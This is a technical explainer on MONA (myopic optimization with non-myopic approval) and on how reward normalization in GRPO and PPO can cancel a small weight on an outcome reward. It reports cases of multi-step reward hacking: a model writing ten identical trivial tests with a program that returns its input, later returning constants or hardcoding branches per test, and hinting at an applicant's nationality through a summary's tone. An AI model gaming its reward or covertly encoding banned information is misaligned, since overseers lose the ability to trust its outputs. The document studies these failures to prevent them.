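# How reward normalization can restore a down-weighted outcome reward to full strength

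## Step approval, outcome reward and the advantage

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, a person or a program turns the results into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions behind high rewards more likely. Many current algorithms first rescale the rewards, or quantities computed from them, so that their spread stays the same from one update to the next. This step, called reward normalization, matters especially when a designer has built the reward from two parts and deliberately made one of them small, because the rescaling acts on the total and may undo that reduction.

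That situation arises in AI safety, where a designer may want an overseer's judgement of each step to guide the agent, with only a slight influence from the outcome, because rewarding outcomes can go wrong.

### Multi-step reward hacking and MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on small programming problems with two steps each. In the first step the model wrote ten test cases for the problem. A fixed language model scored these tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. In the second step the model wrote a program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, less a penalty for long code. (The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, since it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve anything.)

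Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the missing check on coverage. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and expected output, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it switched to programs that return a constant. The measured reward was high, but the score on held-out tests was low.

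Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when at least two of the steps are jointly necessary for the high return and individually insufficient. The coding example meets this definition because a trivial test earns nothing extra by itself, and a program that returns its input fails any decent set of tests. An overseer who looks only at the first step sees ten correct tests.

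The training objective is what ties the two steps together. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent's choice in state sᵢ should maximize the reward of that action plus the expected rewards of everything that follows:

r(sᵢ, uᵢ) + E[ γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, uᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, uᵢ₊₂) + … ]

Here u is the action and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that shrinks later rewards. The reward for passing tests therefore flows back to the writing of the tests. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the later terms and adds the judgement of an overseer:

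rᴵ(sᵢ, uᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, uᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward of the action. The second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is short-sighted, so all the foresight has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into single-step episodes, included the approval in each step's reward, and ran the usual training algorithm on the result. In the coding task, both training runs used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward counted towards the first. The model trained with MONA answered the sorting problem with Python's built-in sorting function. It had a lower measured return than the ordinary agent but a higher score on the held-out tests.

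MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the companion post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah mention that the agent sometimes wrote a program with a separate if-branch for every test case. MONA also requires that the approval not depend on what the action actually led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested a violation of this requirement in a second task, where a model summarizes a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer perfectly. When the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion of the summary with the result that a frozen model reached from it, the hack returned even though the optimization was still myopic, and the trained model began to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

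### A small dose of outcome reward

A MONA agent does not maximize total reward, so it will collect less of it, almost by definition. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, which MONA is meant to prevent, but the agent also misses good strategies when the overseer cannot see why they are good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players in 2016 and later turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, whose hacks people could still detect and patch.

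How much capability MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA yields an optimal agent when approval is ideal, meaning equal to the true future value of the best policy. Real overseers fall short of this. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid world from the original paper, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. With ideal approval, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With approval from a trained classifier, the best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so the gap reflects short training at least as much as a weak overseer. Still, when an agent is safe but mostly fails at its task, a designer has reason to look for a little more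 training signal.

The obvious place to find it is the final result. The designer keeps approval as the main part of the reward and adds a little of the outcome:

r = a + w·o

In this formula, a is the step approval, the score an overseer gives a single action for how useful it looks, without seeing what the action led to. It can include any immediate reward in MONA's sense. The outcome reward o comes from the final result of the episode, such as the fraction of tests passed, and w is its nominal weight. To apply the formula to an early action, the designer waits until the episode ends, then adds w times o to that action's step approval.

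The mixture relaxes MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues do not test it. They do order possible kinds of approval by how much each depends on outcomes, from an overseer's prediction alone to a full replay of the episode, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect more dependence on outcomes to generally bring higher measured reward and less safety. A designer who sets w = 0.1 is trying to stay close to the safe end.

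Invented numbers for the coding task illustrate this designer's idea. Both a and o range from 0 to 1, and the action being scored is writing the tests.

| Tests written in the first step | Approval a | Outcome o | r = a + 0.1·o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and correct | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Partly wrong, with code fitted to them | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

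The designer expects the whole range of the outcome, from complete failure to complete success, to be worth 0.1 points of approval. A good result therefore cannot make up for a clearly lower rating from the overseer, which is why the partly wrong tests lose.

The overseer does not look at coverage, so the varied tests and the trivial ones get the same approval. Only the outcome reward separates them, and it is higher for the trivial tests, which are the hack. The designer accepts this because the gap is 0.04 instead of the 0.40 it would have been at full weight, so the push towards trivial tests should be a tenth as strong. Other influences on training can plausibly counteract a push of that size.

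Most of the safety argument depends on this second expectation. The theoretical case for MONA uses a causal graph, in which an agent has an incentive to control a later state only if a path runs from its action through that state to something it is optimizing. MONA cuts all such paths. Adding w·o restores them for any w above zero, so the remaining protection depends on the outcome term being small.

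Farquhar and colleagues also used a factor of 0.1 in the original coding experiment, but they applied it to the reward for writing tests rather than the reward for code. For the ordinary agent, passing the tests therefore counted ten times as much as writing correct ones. Under MONA, the first step, writing tests, was trained only on its own reward, so the factor changed only that reward's scale.

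The weight w is separate from MONA's optimization horizon, which Farquhar and colleagues call M, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. At M = 1 the method is MONA, and when M is the full length of the episode it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the grid world, larger values of M helped the agent solve the task but also made hacking more common. A designer can leave M at 1 and still add an outcome term to the single step's reward, or set w to zero and raise M, so that later rewards count towards an action without any outcome term in the formula. In the discussion below the companion post, one reply calls the choice between process and outcome feedback and the choice whether to pass rewards back in time "semi-orthogonal". The question about normalization concerns w and arises even when M is 1.

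### From reward to advantage

The training algorithm converts the reward into another number, the advantage, and uses the advantage to update the model. A designer's weight of 0.1 on the outcome reward has its intended effect only if the conversion preserves it.

A language model assigns a probability to every response it might give, and this assignment is its policy, written π. One sampled response or episode is a rollout. Policy-gradient methods collect a batch of rollouts and then adjust the model's parameters in the direction

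g = average of [ A · ∇ log π(u | s) ]

where ∇ log π(u | s) is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of action u in state s, and A is the advantage of that action. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula is linear in A, so advantages a tenth as large give a gradient a tenth as large. The designer's second expectation is this linearity put into words.

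Using the reward itself as A is the simplest choice, but it works badly. With rewards of 1.06 and 1.10, both actions get a strong push upwards, and the small difference between them is hard to detect amid the randomness of which action the model sampled. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. The advantage is how much better the sample did than this baseline. As Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, subtracting the baseline reduces the noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

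The two algorithms that matter most here get their baselines from different places. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, usually relies on a critic: a learned value function V that predicts future reward from the current state. Its advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

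Each δ measures how much better one step went than the critic predicted, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the δs of later steps fade from the sum. An episode with a single step, as in MONA, has only one δ, so the formula reduces to A = r − V(s). PPO also clips its objective, so once an update has moved an action's probability by more than about 20% in the rewarded direction, moving it further brings no gain.

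A critic for a language model is typically another network of about the same size, with all the memory and computation that implies. It is also hard to train when only the last token of a response gets a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave these reasons for Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without a critic. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and compares them with each other:

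Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the list of all rewards in the group and std for their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The group's mean serves as the baseline. For a reward of the form a + w·o, the group would consist of several candidate actions in the same situation, each with its own approval and its own eventual outcome.

GRPO's objective also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, with a coefficient of 0.04 in the original training run. The normalization does not apply to this penalty, so the absolute size of the advantages, and not just their order, affects how far training moves the policy from its starting point.

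### Why practitioners divide by a standard deviation

GRPO's definition includes dividing by a standard deviation. PPO's does not, but most practitioners add this step by subtracting the mean of a whole batch's advantages and dividing by their standard deviation. Training setups differ in which samples share a standard deviation. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes trials of normalization over a single prompt's group, normalization over a minibatch, and no normalization.

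Normalization is meant to keep the step size stable. One task may give rewards in the hundreds and another in hundredths, and a learning rate that suits the first will barely move the policy on the second. The scale also drifts within a single task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes this drift to changes in the policy, the structure of the reward and errors in the critic, and explains that large advantages cause overly aggressive updates while small ones slow learning. PPO's clip helps only with the overly aggressive updates. *Muesli* (2021), which presents a reinforcement learning method tested on Atari games, makes the same point about its own clipping, and adds division by a standard deviation to keep updates from becoming vanishingly small.

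*Muesli* notes a side effect of normalization. Normalized advantages do not become small even when the policy is close to optimal, which removes the natural signal that little is left to gain. The method therefore has to lower its learning rate over time to settle. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) describes advantage normalization as a step size that adjusts itself during training. In its experiments on simulated robots, normalization improved PPO on some tasks and made it worse on others, and the paper does not yet give a precise rule for when to expect each result.

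Bay and Yearick show that in GRPO, subtracting the mean reward preserves the direction of the expected gradient, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective that training optimizes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two groups of responses, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The differences in the second group are a tenth as large and may well reflect a much smaller gap in quality, but group normalization gives both groups the same advantages, about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

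A designer who sets w = 0.1 makes the reward differences that come from the outcome ten times smaller, and relies on them staying small. Does w still have the intended effect after the algorithm divides by the standard deviation?

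## Derivation: dividing by the group's standard deviation

Under group normalization, a weight of 0.1 keeps its effect only if the approval scores in the group vary enough. In the coding example, suppose GRPO samples just two sets of tests for a problem, the varied set with a reward of 1.06 and the trivial set with 1.10. The mean is 1.08 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are −1 and +1. At full weight, the rewards would have been 1.60 and 2.00 and the advantages would still have been −1 and +1, so the weight made no difference.

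If GRPO also samples the partly wrong tests, which have a reward of 0.75, the overseer's lower rating spreads the rewards out and raises the standard deviation to 0.156. The trivial tests then lead the varied ones by 0.26 after normalization, instead of 2. With the outcome reward at full weight, they would lead by 2.25 in this group of three, so the weight of 0.1 cuts the lead to about a ninth, close to what the designer wanted.

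In the extreme case of a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. In larger groups, the result depends on how the rewards are spread.

### Splitting the advantage into two terms

Write Δa for an action's approval minus the group's mean approval, and Δo for its outcome reward minus the group's mean outcome. Subtracting the mean from r = a + w·o leaves Δa + w·Δo, and GRPO divides this by the standard deviation s of the total reward:

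A = (Δa + w·Δo) / s, with s² = σa² + w²σo² + 2w·cov(a, o)

Here σa and σo are the standard deviations of approval and outcome within the group. The covariance cov(a, o) is the average of Δa·Δo, which is positive when actions with higher approval tend to have better outcomes.

The formula for s² is the two-term case of a general identity. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) derives it for any number of reward components, showing that the variance of the total reward equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. The identity holds exactly in every sampled group, however small, and the components need not be independent. The variances and covariances must only be computed from the same samples with the same divisor (some programs divide by the group size G, others by G − 1).

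Suppose the overseer gives every action in the group the same score. Then every Δa is zero, and so are σa and the covariance, which leaves s = w·σo. The advantage becomes

A = w·Δo / (w·σo) = Δo / σo

The weight w appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels exactly. This leaves the advantage that GRPO would compute from the unweighted outcome reward alone, whether w is 0.1 or 0.001.

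At w = 0, a group with equal approval has no reward differences, so its advantages are zero and it does not move the policy. With any positive weight, however small, the same group trains on the outcome at full strength.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same jump for a method that adds a small auxiliary reward to a main reward for the answer. When all answers in a group earn the same main reward, the original method gives them zero advantages. With the auxiliary reward, the advantages have a standard deviation of about one, and the auxiliary coefficient approximately cancels. The coefficient generally does not cancel when the main rewards differ.

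The designer of a + w·o expected the small weight to keep a good outcome from outweighing a clearly lower rating from the overseer, and to make the push towards the outcome a tenth as strong. The first expectation still holds after normalization, because dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the rewards. The second fails when approval is flat, because the bound on the outcome reward does not bound the change in the advantages.

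### Effective weight

Most groups lie somewhere between equal approval and strong disagreement. When approval and outcome are uncorrelated, s² has only two parts, σa² from the approval and w²σo² from the outcome. The outcome's share of the total is its effective weight:

effective weight = w²σo² / s² = w²σo² / (σa² + w²σo²)

The outcome's share of the variance is one half when σa = w·σo. If half of the rollouts succeed and the outcome reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then σo = 0.5, and with w = 0.1 the share is one half at σa = 0.05. The overseer would produce that spread by scoring half of the actions 0.70 and the other half 0.80. If σa is smaller, the outcome accounts for most of the variance.

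The table below works this out for w = 0.1 and σo = 0.5. Dividing by s multiplies every reward difference by 1/s, the amplification factor. The last column compares a successful rollout with a failed one that has the same approval.

| σa | s | Amplification factor | Effective weight of the outcome | Advantage gap, success against failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.255 | 3.9 | 4% | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 14.1 | 50% | 1.41 |
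| 0.01 | 0.051 | 19.6 | 96% | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |

Without division, the gap would be 0.1 in every row. In the top row, the outcome has roughly the small weight the designer gave it, since approval dominates. In the bottom row, the gap is 2, the same as in training on the outcome alone. Even if approval varies slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap is still 98% of that.

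Flat approval is also likely to occur where it does the most harm. In the coding task, varied tests and trivial tests get the same score. More generally, an overseer by definition gives equal approval to actions it cannot tell apart, including hacks it fails to detect. Flat groups will probably also become more common as training proceeds, since a model that has learned to satisfy the overseer will get high scores for nearly everything it samples.

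The effective weight is closely related to a theorem by Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, who study GRPO with several reward functions added together. Their Theorem 1 gives the correlation between one component Rᵢ and the advantage:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ·σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of that component, σ is that of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with all the others. Dividing by σ gives the advantage a variance of one, so the covariance of Rᵢ with A is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/σ, and dividing this by σᵢ gives the correlation. If the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. Setting Rᵢ = w·o gives w·σo/s, whose square is the effective weight. Ichihara and colleagues state the theorem for an unlimited number of samples. In a finite group, the same formula applies to the group's own variances and covariances,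 so the correlation varies from group to group.

They illustrate it with two simulated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The theorem gives correlations with the advantage of 0.20 and 0.98, which correspond to shares of about 4% and 96%. The table's top row has the same 1-to-5 ratio, with w·σo = 0.05 and σa = 0.25. Hu and colleagues give an example with three rewards, one of which has a variance of 14.2 and supplies 91% of the total variance, though it is almost uncorrelated with the other two. Both papers treat this dominance as a defect because GRPO neglects a reward that the designer cares about. A designer who adds a lightly weighted outcome reward, however, relies on approval dominating it, and this fails when approval becomes the component with the low variance.

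### Pass-or-fail outcomes

Outcome rewards are often binary: the program passes or it does not. If k of the G rollouts succeed, then

σo = √(k(G − k)) / G

which is largest, at 0.5, for an even split. In a group with equal approval, the advantages then take only two values. As Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derive for binary rewards, each success gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(G − k)), and multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes neither.

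Bay and Yearick turn this into an exact formula for the update from one prompt. Let s̄₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the successful rollouts and s̄₋ the average over the failed ones. The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the direction that makes successes more likely and failures less likely. For a reward of 1 or 0, GRPO's update is σo·(s̄₊ − s̄₋), which Bay and Yearick call the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, the update is σo²·(s̄₊ − s̄₋), which has the same direction but a different length.

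The identity extends to a weighted outcome under equal approval. Without division, the update is w·σo²·(s̄₊ − s̄₋), so a weight of 0.1 makes it a tenth as long, as intended. With division, the update is σo·(s̄₊ − s̄₋), which no longer depends on w. Division therefore lengthens the update by a factor of 1/(w·σo), which for w = 0.1 is 20 when the group splits evenly. For a single success among eight rollouts, σo is 0.33 and the factor is 30. If that success is the first time the model tries a trivial test, the discovery gets an especially large boost.

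### The ratio within a group and the balance between groups

The strongest objection to this argument is that division does not change the ratio of the two terms. In A = (Δa + w·Δo)/s, both terms are divided by s, so if the approval difference between two actions counted five times as much as the outcome difference before division, it still does afterwards. In a flat group, where all actions are equally approved, the outcome accounts for 100% of the variance with or without division. On this view, normalization does not cancel the down-weighting, and the small outcome term decides between equally approved actions, as the designer intended.

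For a single group, the objection is correct. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlation as in Theorem 1 for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division. Hu and colleagues show that multiplying all advantages in a group by one positive number preserves their signs, order and ratios, and the direction of that group's reward gradient. This still holds with GRPO's clipping, because the clipped objective is proportional to the advantage and so, for given action probabilities, clips the same terms at any scale. For the same reason, clipping does not remove the amplification.

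A training step averages the gradients of many prompts, and each prompt's group has its own standard deviation s. If every group had the same s, dividing by it would be equivalent to changing the learning rate. When s differs, some groups gain weight relative to others, and Hu and colleagues point out that the combined gradient can then change direction. Flat groups, in which rewards differ only because of the outcome, gain the most weight because their s is smallest.

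This example uses a batch of 100 prompts, all with w = 0.1 and σo = 0.5. In 80 of them, approval is the same across the group. In the other 20, it has a standard deviation of 0.25 and is uncorrelated with the outcome. In the next table, the size of a signal is the standard deviation of its contribution to the advantages, summed over the prompts.

| | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
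| Outcome signal from the 80 flat prompts | 80 × 0.05 = 4 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| Approval signal from the other 20 prompts | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | 20 × 0.98 = 19.6 |
| Ratio of outcome to approval | 0.8 | about 4 |

Before the division, the 20 prompts with real disagreement in the overseer's scores outweigh the 80 without any, but afterwards the 80 outweigh the 20 by four to one. The division leaves every ratio within each group unchanged, yet it raises the outcome's share of the whole batch from 17% to 81%, measured by variance as in the definition of effective weight.

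These sums measure the size of the advantages, but how far the policy moves also depends on whether the gradients from different prompts point in similar directions. If eighty flat prompts each reward a quirk of their own problem, their gradients may largely cancel out. A trick that works on every problem, such as writing the same trivial test ten times, produces gradients that reinforce each other, so the example is most relevant to hacks that generalize.

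*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommendation models, gives a general formula for the shift that sums the squared advantages in a group. When each group is normalized by its own standard deviation, computed with the divisor G − 1, the sum is G − 1 whenever the group's rewards differ, however slightly. When all groups share one standard deviation, the sum is proportional to the group's share of the reward variance.

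*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case with nearly the same proportions, from training a planner that produces trajectories for a self-driving car. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for things such as comfort, speed limits and progress, but it becomes zero if the car collides or leaves the drivable area. At the start of reinforcement learning, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and the rewards within these groups differed mostly because of secondary matters such as comfort. Group normalization scaled up these small differences, so the advantages in the safe groups were as large as those in the unsafe groups, and sometimes larger. Training with GRPO improved the planner's speed compliance and progress, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 94.8 to 93.9 out of 100. Dividing by a fixed constant instead raised the score to 97.3.

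Safety corresponds to approval here. The designer wants this large term to dominate, and it is constant in most groups. Comfort corresponds to the lightly weighted outcome. The reward formula gave safety absolute priority within every group, but this did not protect it against the change in balance between groups.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) makes a case for division using a simplified model in which the variance of a prompt's rewards limits how sharply that prompt's objective can curve. When the variance is low, the curvature is also low, so an algorithm can safely take longer steps, and dividing by the small standard deviation lengthens them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, GRPO can converge faster than the same method without division.

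This argument is good if every prompt is a separate goal that the policy should reach as fast as possible. Then o and w·o are the same goal, because the same behaviour maximizes both, and nothing is lost when w cancels. But the designer chose w so that a better outcome on one prompt would count for little next to better-approved behaviour on another. Using a separate step size for each prompt discards that relative weighting.

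### How far the amplification can go

The amplification factor grows without limit as s approaches zero, but the advantages themselves do not. In a normalized group they add up to zero and their squares add up to G. If one of them equals A₁, the other G − 1 must add up to −A₁, so their squares come to at least A₁²/(G − 1). Together these facts give

|A| ≤ √(G − 1)

The bound is about 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. An action reaches it when all the other rewards are equal, as the formula of Fatemi and colleagues shows for a single success. In an example from *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, seven of eight responses have the same reward and the eighth has a reward higher by δ. For any δ above zero, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. These figures use the divisor G − 1, which lowers the bound slightly. So division can restore a down-weighted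 outcome reward to full strength, but in a flat group it cannot make the reward stronger than in ordinary outcome training.

Most programs add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a flat group the advantage is then w·Δo/(w·σo + ε), and the weight cancels only when w·σo is much larger than ε. Ichihara and colleagues use ε = 0.0001 in the code they print for their own method. With that value and σo = 0.5, a weight of 0.1 leaves the outcome at 99.8% of full strength, a weight of 0.01 at 98%, and a weight of 0.001 at 83%. The designer would have to lower w to 0.0002 to halve the outcome's strength.

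The position of the constant also matters. Hu and colleagues place it under the square root in the code for their own method, where a value of 0.0001 acts like additional approval scatter with a standard deviation of 0.01. An outcome with w = 0.1 then keeps 98% of its strength, but one with w = 0.01 keeps only 45%. A designer could also choose a much larger ε in either position. Adding 0.05 to the standard deviation, for instance, would halve the outcome's strength in flat groups at w = 0.1, and an ε far above every s would amount to not normalizing.

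### When approval and outcome are correlated

The table of effective weights assumed no covariance between the two reward terms. In practice, a competent overseer often approves of the actions that turn out well, which makes the covariance positive and s larger. The covariance can be negative when the successes are hacks that the overseer partly detects. The two terms then offset each other in the total reward, so s shrinks and dividing by it amplifies whatever is left.

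In the crossover case, σa and w·σo are both 0.05. If approval and outcome have a correlation of −0.8, then s² = 0.0025 + 0.0025 − 0.004 = 0.001, and s is 0.032 instead of 0.071. At equal approval, a success now leads a failure by 3.2, which is more than the limit of 2 for uncorrelated terms. But most successes in this group have lower approval, so on average they lead the failures by only 0.63, compared with 1.41 when there is no correlation. The overseer's disapproval still reduces the hack's average advantage, but the occasional hack that escapes disapproval is reinforced very strongly.

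The simple formula for the effective weight also fails when the two terms covary. In this example w²σo²/s² is 250%, which can't be a share. Theorem 1 still applies and gives the outcome a correlation of 0.32 with the advantage. If a share is needed, one can split the covariance part of s² equally between the two terms, which makes the outcome's share (w²σo² + w·cov(a, o))/s². The two shares always add up to 100%, and here they are 50% each.

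If the correlation is −1 and σa = w·σo, the two terms cancel completely, so every total reward in the group is equal and the advantages are zero. If the cancellation is slightly imperfect, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the tiny remaining reward differences up to full size.

### Approval that is flat but noisy

Exactly equal scores are common only when the overseer uses a coarse scale, such as whole marks out of ten, but one different score does not change the result much. If seven actions in a group of eight get 0.8 and one gets 0.9, then σa is 0.033. With w = 0.1 and half of the rollouts successful, the outcome's share is still 70%.

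An overseer with a finer scale, such as a language model that returns decimals, may well score the same action 0.80 once and 0.85 the next time. This variation affects σa just as a real difference in quality would, because the algorithm receives only the scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is enough to move a flat group from the bottom row of the table to the second, where the outcome's effective weight is 50%.

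That figure overstates how much the noise helps. Errors unrelated to the action favour different actions at different times, so their effect averages out over many samples, while the outcome reward consistently favours the same action. The noise from approval makes up half of the variance and lowers the amplification, but it offers no lasting resistance to a hack and does not replace an overseer's judgement. At equal approval, the hack's advantage is still 1.41, fourteen times its value without division.

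It also makes training less efficient. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as true quality plus noise and finds that normalization is harmless when rewards are reliable but damaging when they are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a matching lower bound. For a given amount of noise, the smallest possible mean squared error of a prompt's normalized gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance, so halving the variance doubles this minimum error. A group whose outcomes are identical and whose approval varies only through noise therefore contributes a full-sized update made of noise.

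### What changes at convergence

The strength of each update matters less if training continues for long enough and nothing else restrains the policy. The policy that maximizes a + w·o chooses the better outcome among equally approved actions for any positive w. A weight of 0.1 then delays the trivial tests but does not prevent them, with or without normalization. Bay and Yearick likewise point out that, with binary rewards, GRPO and the variant without division both end with every prompt solved but distribute the pressure differently during training.

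Real training runs end before that point, so the delay can matter a lot. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, 150 steps and the reward at full weight, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without it. With w = 0.1 and flat approval, division makes the update for an evenly split group twenty times as large, so a hack that would have stayed rare until the end of training may become dominant early.

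Dividing by the standard deviation changes the endpoint of training when the objective includes GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, usually the starting model, because division strengthens the outcome reward's effect but not the penalty. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a coefficient β sets its strength.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) calculates where training settles when there are only two possible answers and the groups are large. Let π be the probability of the answer with the higher reward and π₀ its probability in the reference model. The policy stops changing when

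β·(π − π₀) = √(π(1 − π))

The size of the reward difference does not appear in this equation, only its sign. For two equally approved answers whose outcomes differ by 1, the same calculation without division gives

β·(π − π₀) = w·π(1 − π)

and here w matters. The following table solves both equations for an answer that starts at a probability of 1%, with the coefficient of 0.04 from GRPO's original training run.

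| Nominal weight w | Final probability without division | Final probability with division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 99.8% |

Without division, the penalty keeps the favoured answer close to its starting probability when w is 0.01, but only partly restrains it when w is 0.1. With division, the penalty makes almost no difference, and the favoured answer ends at the same probability for all three weights. A small weight limits the outcome reward's influence in the long run only if something of fixed size, such as the penalty, opposes that reward, and division removes this limit in flat groups.

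With finite groups, the probability of the favoured answer should settle somewhat below 99.8%. Once it exceeds 99%, most groups of eight contain only that answer, so their advantages are zero and only the penalty acts. Fatemi and colleagues observed this when they trained a model with GRPO on eight mathematics problems and found that progress stalled once the model had solved them all. The resting point can also depend on where training begins. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, for binary rewards, the success rate under GRPO follows an iteration that can have more than one end value. These values depend on the reference model's success rate, and complete success is almost always one of them.

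Some implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing. The division then scales the outcome and the penalty equally within a group, so they keep the proportion that the designer chose, and w again sets the outcome's weight relative to β. However, the strength of the penalty now varies. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calculates that for binary rewards this placement multiplies the penalty by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the prompt, so the factor differs between prompts and changes during training. For a flat group with a weighted outcome, the factor is about 1/w times larger, which strengthens the push towards the reference model as well as towards the outcome.

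## Derivation: batch-wide normalization, critics and return scaling

Batch-wide normalization divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it cannot shift the balance between prompts as group normalization does by using a separate divisor for each prompt. It can still cancel w if approval adds little or no variation to the advantages across the batch. A critic can cause this even when the overseer's scores vary widely.

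### One divisor for all prompts

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of batch-wide normalization. The basic version, which can work with a single rollout per prompt, subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The other version samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and subtracts the group's mean, but divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch because the group's own can come close to zero.

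The version with group means is easy to apply to the earlier batch of 100 prompts, in which 80 have flat approval and 20 have an approval spread of 0.25. The remaining variance is 0.0025 in the flat prompts and 0.065 in the others, so for the batch

s² = 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.065 = 0.015

This makes s about 0.122, so dividing by s multiplies every advantage by about 8.2. The outcome signal from the flat prompts grows from 4 to 33, and the approval signal from the other prompts grows from 5 to 41. The ratio of outcome signal to approval signal stays at 0.8, whereas group normalization raised it to about 4.

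That result depends on the 20 prompts where the overseer's scores differ. In the next table, the number of these prompts decreases while w = 0.1 and σo = 0.5 stay fixed. The last column again compares a success with a failure that has the same approval.

| Prompts with varied approval, of 100 | s | Amplification factor | Effective weight of the outcome | Advantage gap, success against failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
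| 100 | 0.255 | 3.9 | 4% | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 8.2 | 17% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 14.1 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 17.9 | 80% | 1.79 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |

In the bottom row, s equals w·σo, so dividing by s cancels w, just as in a single flat group. Without the division, the effective weights would be the same, but the gap would stay at 0.1. Normalization keeps the total size of the advantages constant, so the outcome's advantages grow as the overseer's scores become more alike.

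Many PPO implementations compute the standard deviation over a minibatch instead of the full batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these statistics are noisy when minibatches are small. For a down-weighted outcome, the noise does not average out. With eight random prompts from the example in each minibatch, 17% of minibatches contain only flat prompts. In those minibatches, the factor is 20 and w cancels. Over all minibatches, the ratio of outcome signal to approval signal rises from 0.8 to about 1.2. With 32 prompts, fewer than one minibatch in a thousand is entirely flat.

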